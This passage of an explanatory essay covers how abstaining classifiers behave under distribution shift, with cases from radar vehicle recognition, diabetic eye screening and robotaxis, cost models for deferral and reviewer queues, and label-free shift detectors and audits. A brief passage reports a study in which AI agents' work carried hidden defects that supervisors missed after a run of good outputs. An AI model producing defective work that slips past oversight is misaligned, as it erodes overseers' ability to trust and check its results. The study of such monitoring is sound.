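Without abstention, the best version of the system named about 77% of 3,600 profiles correctly. With abstention, accuracy among declared profiles rose to 91%, at a declaration rate of 58%. The number of wrong answers fell from about 840 to 190, but the number of correct ones also fell, from about 2,760 to 1,910. More than half of the 1,500 or so abstentions were therefore on profiles that the system could have named correctly. (The two versions differ slightly in another setting, so this split is approximate.)

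The rates varied widely by vehicle. For one hostile type, the system answered 76% of profiles and got 14% of those answers wrong. For one friendly or neutral type, it answered 39% and got 4% wrong. If the hostile type became common and the other rare, coverage and selective risk would both rise, even if each type's profiles stayed the same.

The share of vehicles that are hostile matters even more. Turnbaugh used equal numbers of hostile and other vehicles, which is convenient for testing but unlikely on a real road. In the table below, only the share of hostile vehicles changes, while the threshold and the results for each vehicle type stay the same.

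| Share of hostile vehicles | Declaration rate | Wrong among all declared | Friendly or neutral among those called hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 62% | 8% | 34% |

Both overall rates improve slightly, but a third of the vehicles the system calls hostile are now friendly or neutral. This happens even though the system makes this mistake on only 3% of friendly and neutral vehicles, because they outnumber hostile ones nine to one.

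Laine's framework allows for this by limiting errors in two ways. Engineers usually ask what share of hostile vehicles the system recognises, but a soldier who sees the label "hostile" needs to know what share of vehicles with that label are hostile, which depends on what else is on the road. A limit on overall selective risk would not address the problem.

### A slightly steeper view

In an extended test, Turnbaugh also ran the system on profiles recorded at a depression angle of 10°, while the templates came from profiles recorded at 6° to 8°. Turnbaugh reports the same tests for an earlier method by Mark Friend, also of the Institute. Both methods can combine several looks at a vehicle from angles one degree apart.

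In the table, "missed" means the system called a declared hostile vehicle friendly or neutral. All rows use the same radar polarisation, and the arrows go from the original angle to the steeper one.

| Method | Looks | Declaration rate | Missed hostile vehicles among those declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnbaugh | 1 | 55% → 54% | 7% → 16% |
| Turnbaugh | 2 | 55% → 57% | 7% → 9% |
| Turnbaugh | 5 | 59% → 68% | 5% → 6% |
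| Turnbaugh | 10 | 69% → 68% | 0% → 2% |
| Friend | 2 | 56% → 50% | 5% → 14% |
| Friend | 5 | 88% → 53% | 5% → 15% |
| Friend | 10 | 99% → 52% | 5% → 12% |

With one look, the error rate of Turnbaugh's system more than doubled while its declaration rate barely changed, so an operator who counted only abstentions would not have noticed the problem. With ten looks, Friend's method abstained on nearly half the profiles instead of 1%, which an operator would certainly have noticed, but its error rate on the rest still more than doubled.

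More looks helped Turnbaugh's system a great deal, probably because errors caused by one awkward angle can cancel out. The near-perfect results with ten looks deserve some caution, however. Turnbaugh searched many settings and reported the best, which tends to flatter the winner. Some numbers also recur in different tables in a way that suggests copying mistakes, so differences of a point or two mean little. (The Institute's repository marks *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar*, apparently Friend's dissertation, as withdrawn, and gives no reason. The figures for that method here are Turnbaugh's.)

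Turnbaugh states that the classifier was trained at the original angle and tested at the steeper one, but does not say that the rejection thresholds stayed the same. The results are labelled as optimisation results, and the thresholds for Friend's method appear to have been chosen again. Across nine versions of that method at the steeper angle, the share of declared hostile vehicles recognised as hostile is never below 85.0%, and the declaration rate is never below 50.2%. Several values are just above 85% or 50%, as one would expect if the optimiser had to satisfy those limits on the new data.

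If so, the table shows the best operating points available at the steeper angle. A system that kept its old threshold could do worse on either rate. It is hard to find public radar tests that keep one rejection threshold fixed as conditions change and report both rates, even though a deployed system would face that situation.

Kim (2008), also from the Institute, tried to choose thresholds with changing conditions in mind. *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques* simulates a battlefield and separates the inputs an engineer can control, such as thresholds, from those that vary on their own. The method that modelled both kinds together held up best outside the range of settings used to design it. But Kim assumed the classifier's error curves, so the simulation could not show how a new angle changes them.

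Leap (2008) observes in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems* that users often operate a system in surroundings quite unlike those where it was developed. Leap proposes giving them a range of thresholds, each with its own non-declaration rate and level of confidence, so that a commander could choose between more answers and fewer errors. The listed rates would still come from the development data, and the user would need labeled data from the new surroundings to correct them.

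### Vehicles outside the library

Radar researchers call a vehicle of an unseen class a confuser, or an "out-of-library" target. In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) tested a classifier with variants of its known vehicles, four confusers, and patches of ground containing no vehicle. In *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2007) ran similar tests with a different kind of image filter.

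Testing variants and confusers together makes sense because accepting more variants requires a lower threshold, while rejecting more confusers requires a higher one. The system should accept a T-72 with unfamiliar equipment but reject an unfamiliar vehicle that resembles a T-72. If a steeper view lowers the scores of known vehicles, an engineer can lower the threshold to restore coverage, but the system will then accept more confusers.

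*Target-centered models and information-theoretic segmentation for automatic target recognition* (2003) reports performance for different confuser-rejection thresholds and operating conditions, which makes this kind of trade-off easier to study. Many other papers use a curve that covers all possible thresholds, as Srinivas (2013) does for outlier rejection on MSTAR in *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification*. Like the area under a risk-coverage curve, such a curve does not show how a threshold set under old conditions would perform under new ones.

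Friend's method called a vehicle unknown if its profile lay farther from the nearest known class than any correctly classified training profile had. A single odd training profile could therefore make the rule very permissive. With two looks, the method recognised only 35% of unknown vehicles as unknown at the original angle and 20% at the steeper angle.

More looks did not always help. When Leap repeated Friend's approach, the share of unknown vehicles recognised as unknown fell from 68% with five looks to 59% with ten. Leap's explanation is that a vehicle's profile changes so much between angles that averaging over ten of them moved even known vehicles further from their own class, which made known and unknown vehicles harder to tell apart.

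Turnbaugh instead trained a separate detector for each known type to tell it from the other nine. With one look, the detectors in the complete system recognised 66% of unknown vehicles at the original angle and 53% at the steeper one. With ten looks, they recognised 95% and 83%.

These rates look much better than Friend's, but they leave out how often the detectors reject vehicles they should know. Turnbaugh tested the better type of detector by itself and reported an overall accuracy of 80.6%. The detailed counts are less encouraging:

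| | Number tested | Detector was right |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles of unknown vehicles | 18,000 | 17,095 (95%) |
| Profiles of known vehicles | 3,600 | 322 (9%) |

The detectors labeled nearly every test profile unknown. Five sixths of the profiles did come from unknown vehicles, so a rule that rejected every profile would have scored 83.3%, higher than the detectors did.

The accuracy figures for the complete system would not reveal this problem. For each known type, Turnbaugh calculates accuracy as

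$$\frac{\text{correctly named}}{\text{all profiles} - \text{called unknown} - \text{not declared}}$$

The denominator excludes known vehicles that the detector wrongly labels unknown, so these errors cannot lower the result. The tables have no separate column for them either. If "unknown" counts as a declaration, the system may have named far fewer vehicles than its declaration rate suggests. An operator would experience these cases as excess abstention, because the system gave no useful answer for a known vehicle type.

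### Eye screening in clinics

Most records of systems in daily use come from civilian settings, and screening for diabetic eye disease is one of the better documented examples. A nurse photographs the back of the patient's eye, and the system either grades the photograph or abstains because the image quality is too poor. A blurred or dark photograph goes to a person, or the patient has to travel to a specialist.

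Researchers in Thailand studied automated grading of diabetic retinopathy before and during its use in clinics. The earlier study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared a system with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. Because all the photographs were gradable, the study could measure errors on usable photographs but could not estimate how often the system would refuse one in a clinic.

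Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed the system in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. The system rejected many photographs as ungradable. They found that the nurses' surroundings affected both the system's performance and the nurses' routines. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai and was one of the first published studies of its kind.

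The refusals were predictable once the system moved from a selected set of photographs to everything the clinics produced. They do not by themselves show that the system had become less accurate, because a strict quality check may keep selective risk low by refusing poor photographs. Observation and interviews are good ways to learn about the burden this creates, but not to count wrong grades among the accepted photographs.

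In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system gave its results during the patient's visit, and retina specialists also checked every photograph as a safety measure. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and included 7,651 patients. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting disease that threatened the patient's sight.

The abstention rate is harder to work out from the published totals. The study reports that 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, were referred for eye disease, low vision or ungradable photographs. If that share rose next year, the cause could be more disease or worse photographs, and the clinics would need to count the reasons for referral separately to tell which. The other 5,239 patients were not referred, so any sight-threatening disease among them would have been an unnoticed error if the specialists had not also looked.

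National programmes can't have specialists check everything indefinitely, since that would remove most of the saving. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 consecutive screening episodes in England. The evaluation supported a system in which people examine every case the software marks as diseased and a random 10% of those it marks as clear. The random checks give the programme some direct evidence about disease the software misses.

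The same review describes a Scottish system tested on 11 years of past screening. It could have reduced manual grading to about 44% of episodes, a coverage of about 56%, while detecting 96.6% of observable disease. The 3.4% it missed is a share of disease, so it differs from selective risk, which is the error rate among the episodes the system grades itself. If 200 of 1,000 patients had disease, the system would miss about 7 of those 200. In a population where 400 of 1,000 had disease, it would miss about 14 at the same detection rate and send more patients to human graders.

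Cameras and patients can change considerably over eleven years. A single average for the whole period can't show whether the error rate drifted, but calculating the rate for each year from the same records could.

### Visible abstentions and hidden errors

Abstentions also draw attention when they slow a service down. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars reportedly sent a surge of requests for remote staff to confirm what the cars should do. Such a request is a form of abstention, and a power cut is an unusually clear example of a sudden shift because it changes conditions for many cars at once.

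But the surge in requests isn't enough to calculate either rate. For coverage, Waymo would also need to know how many similar decisions the cars made without asking. For selective risk, someone would have to review those decisions and judge which were wrong. A car that waits in traffic for help is obvious to everyone behind it, but one that misjudges an intersection without asking may go unnoticed unless it causes a collision or a complaint.

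Evidence of an error also tends to arrive for some answers and not others. In eye screening, a patient referred by mistake sees a specialist, who discovers that the eye is healthy. A patient whose disease the system missed goes home, and the mistake may be discovered only at the next screening or when the patient's sight gets worse. Military users may never be able to check reliably what a distant vehicle was.

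Errors are harder to find by checking a sample when they are rare. Suppose an eye-screening system marks 1,000 patients as clear, five of them wrongly. If people check a random 100 of these patients, they will find no errors about 60% of the time.

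## Silent errors, excess abstention and how to monitor them

Raising a threshold turns some silent errors and some correct answers into abstentions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention, and on what reviewers do with the extra cases.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs $C_e$ and an abstention costs $C_a$. If the system's answer to input $x$ has a probability $p(x)$ of being wrong, answering costs $p(x)\,C_e$ on average and abstaining costs $C_a$. Answering is cheaper when

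$$p(x) < \frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

Chow's rejection rule answers or abstains on each input, whichever has the lower expected loss, so no other rule has a lower expected loss overall. If one error is as bad as 20 abstentions, the system should answer whenever the probability of error is below 5%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter as long as it falls on the right side of the limit. But a shift can move the error rate for a group of images across the limit without changing their scores. In the haze example, the recogniser gets 3.2% of its answers wrong in the lower score band (0.70 to 0.90) on the calibration mix and 9.4% in the hazier place. It should therefore answer images in that band on the calibration mix but abstain on them in the hazier place.

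*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. An engineer would still have to set those thresholds with data from the conditions in which the classifier will be used.

If the system's probabilities were correct, an operator could measure silent errors without labels. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. If lowering the threshold slightly makes the system answer another 1% of inputs, each with a 5% chance of error, the share of inputs answered wrongly rises by 0.05 percentage points. Adding up these increases gives the total error rate. With the sensor fault, however, this method would underestimate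 the errors. Scores of 0.90 or more would imply that at most 10% of the answers on faulty images were wrong, but the true figure is 30%.

### What each failure costs

The table applies the 20-to-1 cost ratio to 1,000 images from each mix, with the threshold fixed at 0.70. One abstention costs one unit, and the costs are calculated from unrounded error counts.

| Images | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Total cost |
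|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration mix | 22 | 150 | 594 |
| 60% haze | 43 | 400 | 1,264 |
| 60% sensor fault | 178 | 70 | 3,634 |

The sensor fault costs almost three times as much as the haze, but it looks best to anyone monitoring the workload, because reviewers receive less than half the planned number of images. Abstaining on every image would cost 1,000, which is less than the recogniser costs in either changed condition.

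### When reviewers can't keep up

These totals give every abstention the same weight. Suppose 1,000 images arrive every hour and the reviewers can clear 200. They can handle the planned 150 abstentions an hour, but the hazier mix adds 200 images to the backlog every hour. After eight hours, 1,600 images are waiting, and a newly deferred image will wait about eight hours. If the haze then lifts, the backlog shrinks by only 50 images an hour and takes another 32 hours to clear.

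*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats the reviewers as a queue. If $\lambda$ inputs arrive per hour, the system abstains on a share $r$, and $k$ reviewers each clear $\mu$ cases per hour, the queue stays stable only if

$$\lambda\,r < k\,\mu$$

When there are too few reviewers, the proposed remedy is to loosen the error target until they can handle the abstentions. In the haze, the recogniser would have to answer 200 more images an hour, all with scores below 0.70. If it got 30% of those wrong, silent errors would rise from 43 to 103 an hour. The reviewers could keep up with the queue, but only because the operator had set the error rate to suit staffing.

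*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of congestion to Chow's comparison. The system defers a question only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes, so the best confidence threshold falls as the backlog grows. Suppose each hour of delay costs half as much as a review. With an eight-hour wait, a deferral costs as much as five reviews instead of one, and the highest acceptable probability of error rises from 5% to 25%.

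Their system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It gets a label only after it defers a question and an expert reaches that question in the queue. If it relied on early results without allowing for chance, a few lucky answers at one confidence level could lead it to accept every answer at that level, and it would then get no more labels there to correct the mistake.

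The algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy still plausible given the labels so far. In a run of 50,000 questions, its formula requires about 260 reviewed answers at one level, all correct, before the algorithm treats that level as more than 95% accurate. On medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues found that accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but was essential for keeping costs low when they did not.

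The analysis assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once the algorithm has learned to accept a level, it may receive few or no new labels there, so it could miss a later shift entirely.

### How people handle deferred cases

An abstention rate contains no information about what happens to the deferred cases, so *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates the people and the system together. Chow's rule can include this too. If a reviewer gets input $x$ wrong with probability $h(x)$, and $C_a$ now covers only the reviewer's time, then answering is cheaper when

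$$p(x) < \frac{C_a}{C_e} + h(x)$$

Suppose reviewers misread 10% of the hazy images that the recogniser currently answers. The limit is then 15%, which equals the recogniser's error rate on those images, so deferring them would gain nothing.

Researchers who simulate selective classifiers often assume that people handle a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. For each patient with acute respiratory failure, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, so an AI could show its prediction for one condition and withhold its prediction for another. When it withheld one, the screen displayed "the model defers to you".

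The AI's prediction was wrong in all but about one in nine of the decisions in the table. In those, the prediction was right, but the researchers withheld it to imitate an imperfect abstention rule.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

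Deferring brought unnecessary treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed above it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the AI's abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had confirmed that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference.

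The overall fall from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments is statistically significant. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so the order may have affected the results. Even so, it would be unwise to estimate a system's performance by assuming that people judge deferred cases with their usual accuracy.

A threshold also changes which cases people see. In the haze example, the share of hazy images in the review queue rises from 40% to 90%. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied queues dominated by one class. On chest X-rays, a system that used the maximum softmax probability to abstain on about 10% of all images deferred 48% of the rarer class, which made up 3% of its training images.

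They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. In groups that saw mostly one kind of picture, people were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after giving the same answer many times in a row, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. If so, telling reviewers that the queue may contain mostly one kind could help, but the study did not test this.

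Accuracy in the galaxy study did not fall over the 150 pictures, so reviewers do not always tire in a session of that length. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose deferring less as reviewers tire, and their method beat fixed rules in tests. But the tests used simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises briefly and then declines, so the results show how to respond to fatigue but not how much to expect.

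Abstentions may also affect how people treat the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on personal finance in which people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the AI's advice if it sometimes abstained, while other people tended to accept less. The advice was always appropriate, so accepting more of it was an improvement. After a shift that raised the error rate, these self-described experts might accept more silent errors.

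### Strict and permissive thresholds

The main argument for a strict threshold is that silent errors continue until someone finds them. The haze shows up in the queue within an hour, but if the sensor fault goes unnoticed for a day at 1,000 images an hour, it costs about 73,000 units more than normal operation.

People supervising the system may also miss such errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents that sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a run of good answers quickly makes people less watchful.

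Extra reviews can also be cheap compared with the errors they prevent. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a system that flagged mammograms for an additional human reading. At the setting used, it flagged 1,345 cases, and the extra readings led to 11 cancer diagnoses. A simulated setting that flagged fewer cases would have sent 896 for review and found 10 of the 11. The last cancer therefore took 449 extra readings. At about a minute each, that is roughly seven hours of work, which many screening programmes would accept. (A difference of one cancer is too small to estimate the trade-off precisely.)

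One argument for a permissive threshold is that an abstention helps only if someone reviews it in time and well. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who check an AI's draft only when the risk of an error seems high enough to justify their time. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and reviewers' time becomes scarcer. In the model, reviewers then check only the riskiest drafts and let more of the others through. A system can therefore abstain more often without making the final decisions safer.

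A more permissive threshold can also let reviewers concentrate on difficult cases. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the AI had marked as normal than on those where it had no confident prediction. This is a good use of their time if the markings are reliable, but it leaves less time to catch a wrong one.

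In the example, a strict threshold would be a poor use of the 50 reviews an hour that are spare under normal conditions. At the lower band's calibration error rate of 3.2%, deferring 50 more images would prevent fewer than two errors an hour, reducing losses by 32 units. The sensor fault increases losses by about 3,000 units an hour compared with normal operation, so even if it is rare, those 50 reviews would probably be more useful for checking accepted images.

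### The coverage-bound detector

Operators can look for a shift without any labels by checking whether coverage has changed. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into an alarm:

1. Choose ten coverages spread between 10% and 100%, leaving out 100% itself.
2. For each one, use unlabelled images from the original population to find a threshold and a lower limit on its coverage. The limit is a binomial one, like Clopper-Pearson, and is meant to hold except with probability 1%.
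3. During use, take a window of recent inputs and calculate its coverage at each of the ten thresholds.
4. Wherever coverage is below the limit, record the shortfall. Count zero for the other thresholds and average all ten.
5. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds the average significantly above zero.

The search in step 2 halves the range of scores in the same way as Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm for selective risk. The gap in that algorithm's proof does not affect this search, because half the images score at or above the middle score, whatever the images are. The search therefore follows the same path through the ranks every time.

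The t-test in step 5 is less convincing. The limits apply to the whole population, so coverage in a small window of ordinary images will often fall below them by chance. The test also counts each image ten times, once for each threshold, as if these were independent observations. An operator would do better to run the detector on windows of ordinary images and set the alarm level from the results.

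Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet with noise, rotation, zoom, deliberately misleading changes and unseen classes. The table shows the share of shifted windows the detector missed with one network, averaged over all the shifts, when 5% of ordinary windows caused a false alarm. The comparison method applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the softmax values.

| Images in the window | Missed by the coverage detector | Missed by the comparison method |
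|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 67% |
| 50 | 17% | 27% |
| 100 | 20% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

Larger drops in accuracy were generally easier to detect. On photographs collected because they fool classifiers, the detector missed none of the windows of ten. On slightly zoomed images, which reduced accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, it missed 67% of windows of 100. The detector is also fast because it stores only the ten thresholds and limits. With a million original images, each check took about half a millisecond, compared with 97 seconds for the comparison method.

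The haze would be easy to detect because it lowers coverage at the 0.70 threshold from 85% to 60%. The sensor fault raises coverage from 85% to 93% at 0.70 and from about 40% to 75% at 0.90, so a detector with only lower limits would miss it. The earlier mix of haze and faulty images has a selective risk of 12%, but the same detector would miss it too, because coverage stays at 85% at 0.70 and rises to 54% at 0.90.

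Bar-Shalom and colleagues also describe a version with upper limits, which could detect both cases. They did not test it, because none of the shifts they tried made the network more confident. No version could detect the captured vehicles from the earlier example, since their scores do not change.

Detectors can also raise alarms about harmless shifts, as those in *SHIFT-JEV* did. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to avoid such alarms by tracking disagreement between models instead of changes in the inputs. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the population changes, and without labels it could not detect the captured vehicles either.

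### Auditing accepted answers

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 100 accepted images and raise an alarm if they find six or more errors. If the selective risk is $R$, the number of errors roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $100R$, so

$$\Pr[\text{alarm}] \approx 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{5} e^{-100R}\,\frac{(100R)^j}{j!}$$

| Images | Selective risk | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
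| Calibration mix | 2.6% | 5% |
| 60% haze | 7.2% | 72% |
| Haze and fault, coverage unchanged | 12% | 98% |
| 60% sensor fault | 19% | nearly 100% |

The audit is therefore most reliable for the shifts that the coverage detector misses. Checking 200 images and raising an alarm at ten errors would detect the haze 91% of the time, with a 4% false alarm rate.

The reviewers have time for only 50 extra images an hour, so they can complete an audit of 100 images every two hours. At that rate, the audits would produce about one false alarm in 40 hours of normal operation. In the haze, the queue would take up all the reviewers' time, so the operator has to set aside some of them for audits in advance.

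The sample should include accepted answers at every score. Under the sensor fault, 98% of the errors have scores of 0.90 or more, so checking only the least confident answers would miss most of them. Reviewers should also label the images without seeing the system's answer, since they may look less carefully once they have seen it. If they overlooked 30% of the errors, the chance of detecting the haze would drop from 72% to about 39%.

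Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label a large number of images and a small number of human labels to correct for its mistakes. If the second model estimates that 9% of accepted answers are wrong, but its estimate is one percentage point too high on the images humans labeled, the corrected estimate is 8%. Poor labels from the second model make the correction less precise, but the method still limits false alarms over the whole monitoring period. It does not guarantee that the operator will detect a harmful shift quickly.

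### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the operator can raise the threshold, recalibrate it, or stop the system from answering. The table shows the cost of two of these options for 1,000 images, with the number of abstentions in brackets. It assumes that every abstention still costs one unit.

| Response | Calibration mix | 60% haze | 60% sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 0.70 | 594 (150) | 1,264 (400) | 3,634 (70) |
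| Raise it to 0.90 | 757 (595) | 892 (820) | 3,742 (250) |
| Stop answering | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) |

Raising the threshold is quick and needs no labels. Of these options, it does the least harm in the haze, but it makes the effects of the sensor fault slightly worse and does considerable harm if the alarm is false. The audit can help the operator choose, because it shows whether most errors score below 0.90, as about nine in ten do in the haze, or above it, as nearly all do with the fault.

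Recalibration takes longer. To certify a 5% error target at one threshold chosen in advance, with a 10% chance of failure, the engineer needs at least 45 accepted images without an error. At a threshold of 0.90 in the haze, the recogniser accepts 18% of images, so about 250 must arrive to provide 45 to label. If the recogniser gets any of those 45 wrong, the engineer needs more. With the sensor fault, labelling new images would not produce a useful threshold, because the recogniser is most often wrong when its scores are highest. The engineer would need a different confidence score or a way to identify the faulty images.

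Stopping is the easiest of these options to carry out for the sensor fault, but it sends 1,000 images an hour to reviewers who can clear 200. The operator would need more reviewers or would have to decide which images can go without an answer. The recogniser can keep running in the background with its answers hidden. If the reviewers choose their 200 images at random, the engineer can use their labels to estimate how often the recogniser is wrong at each score and decide when it is safe to switch the answers back on.
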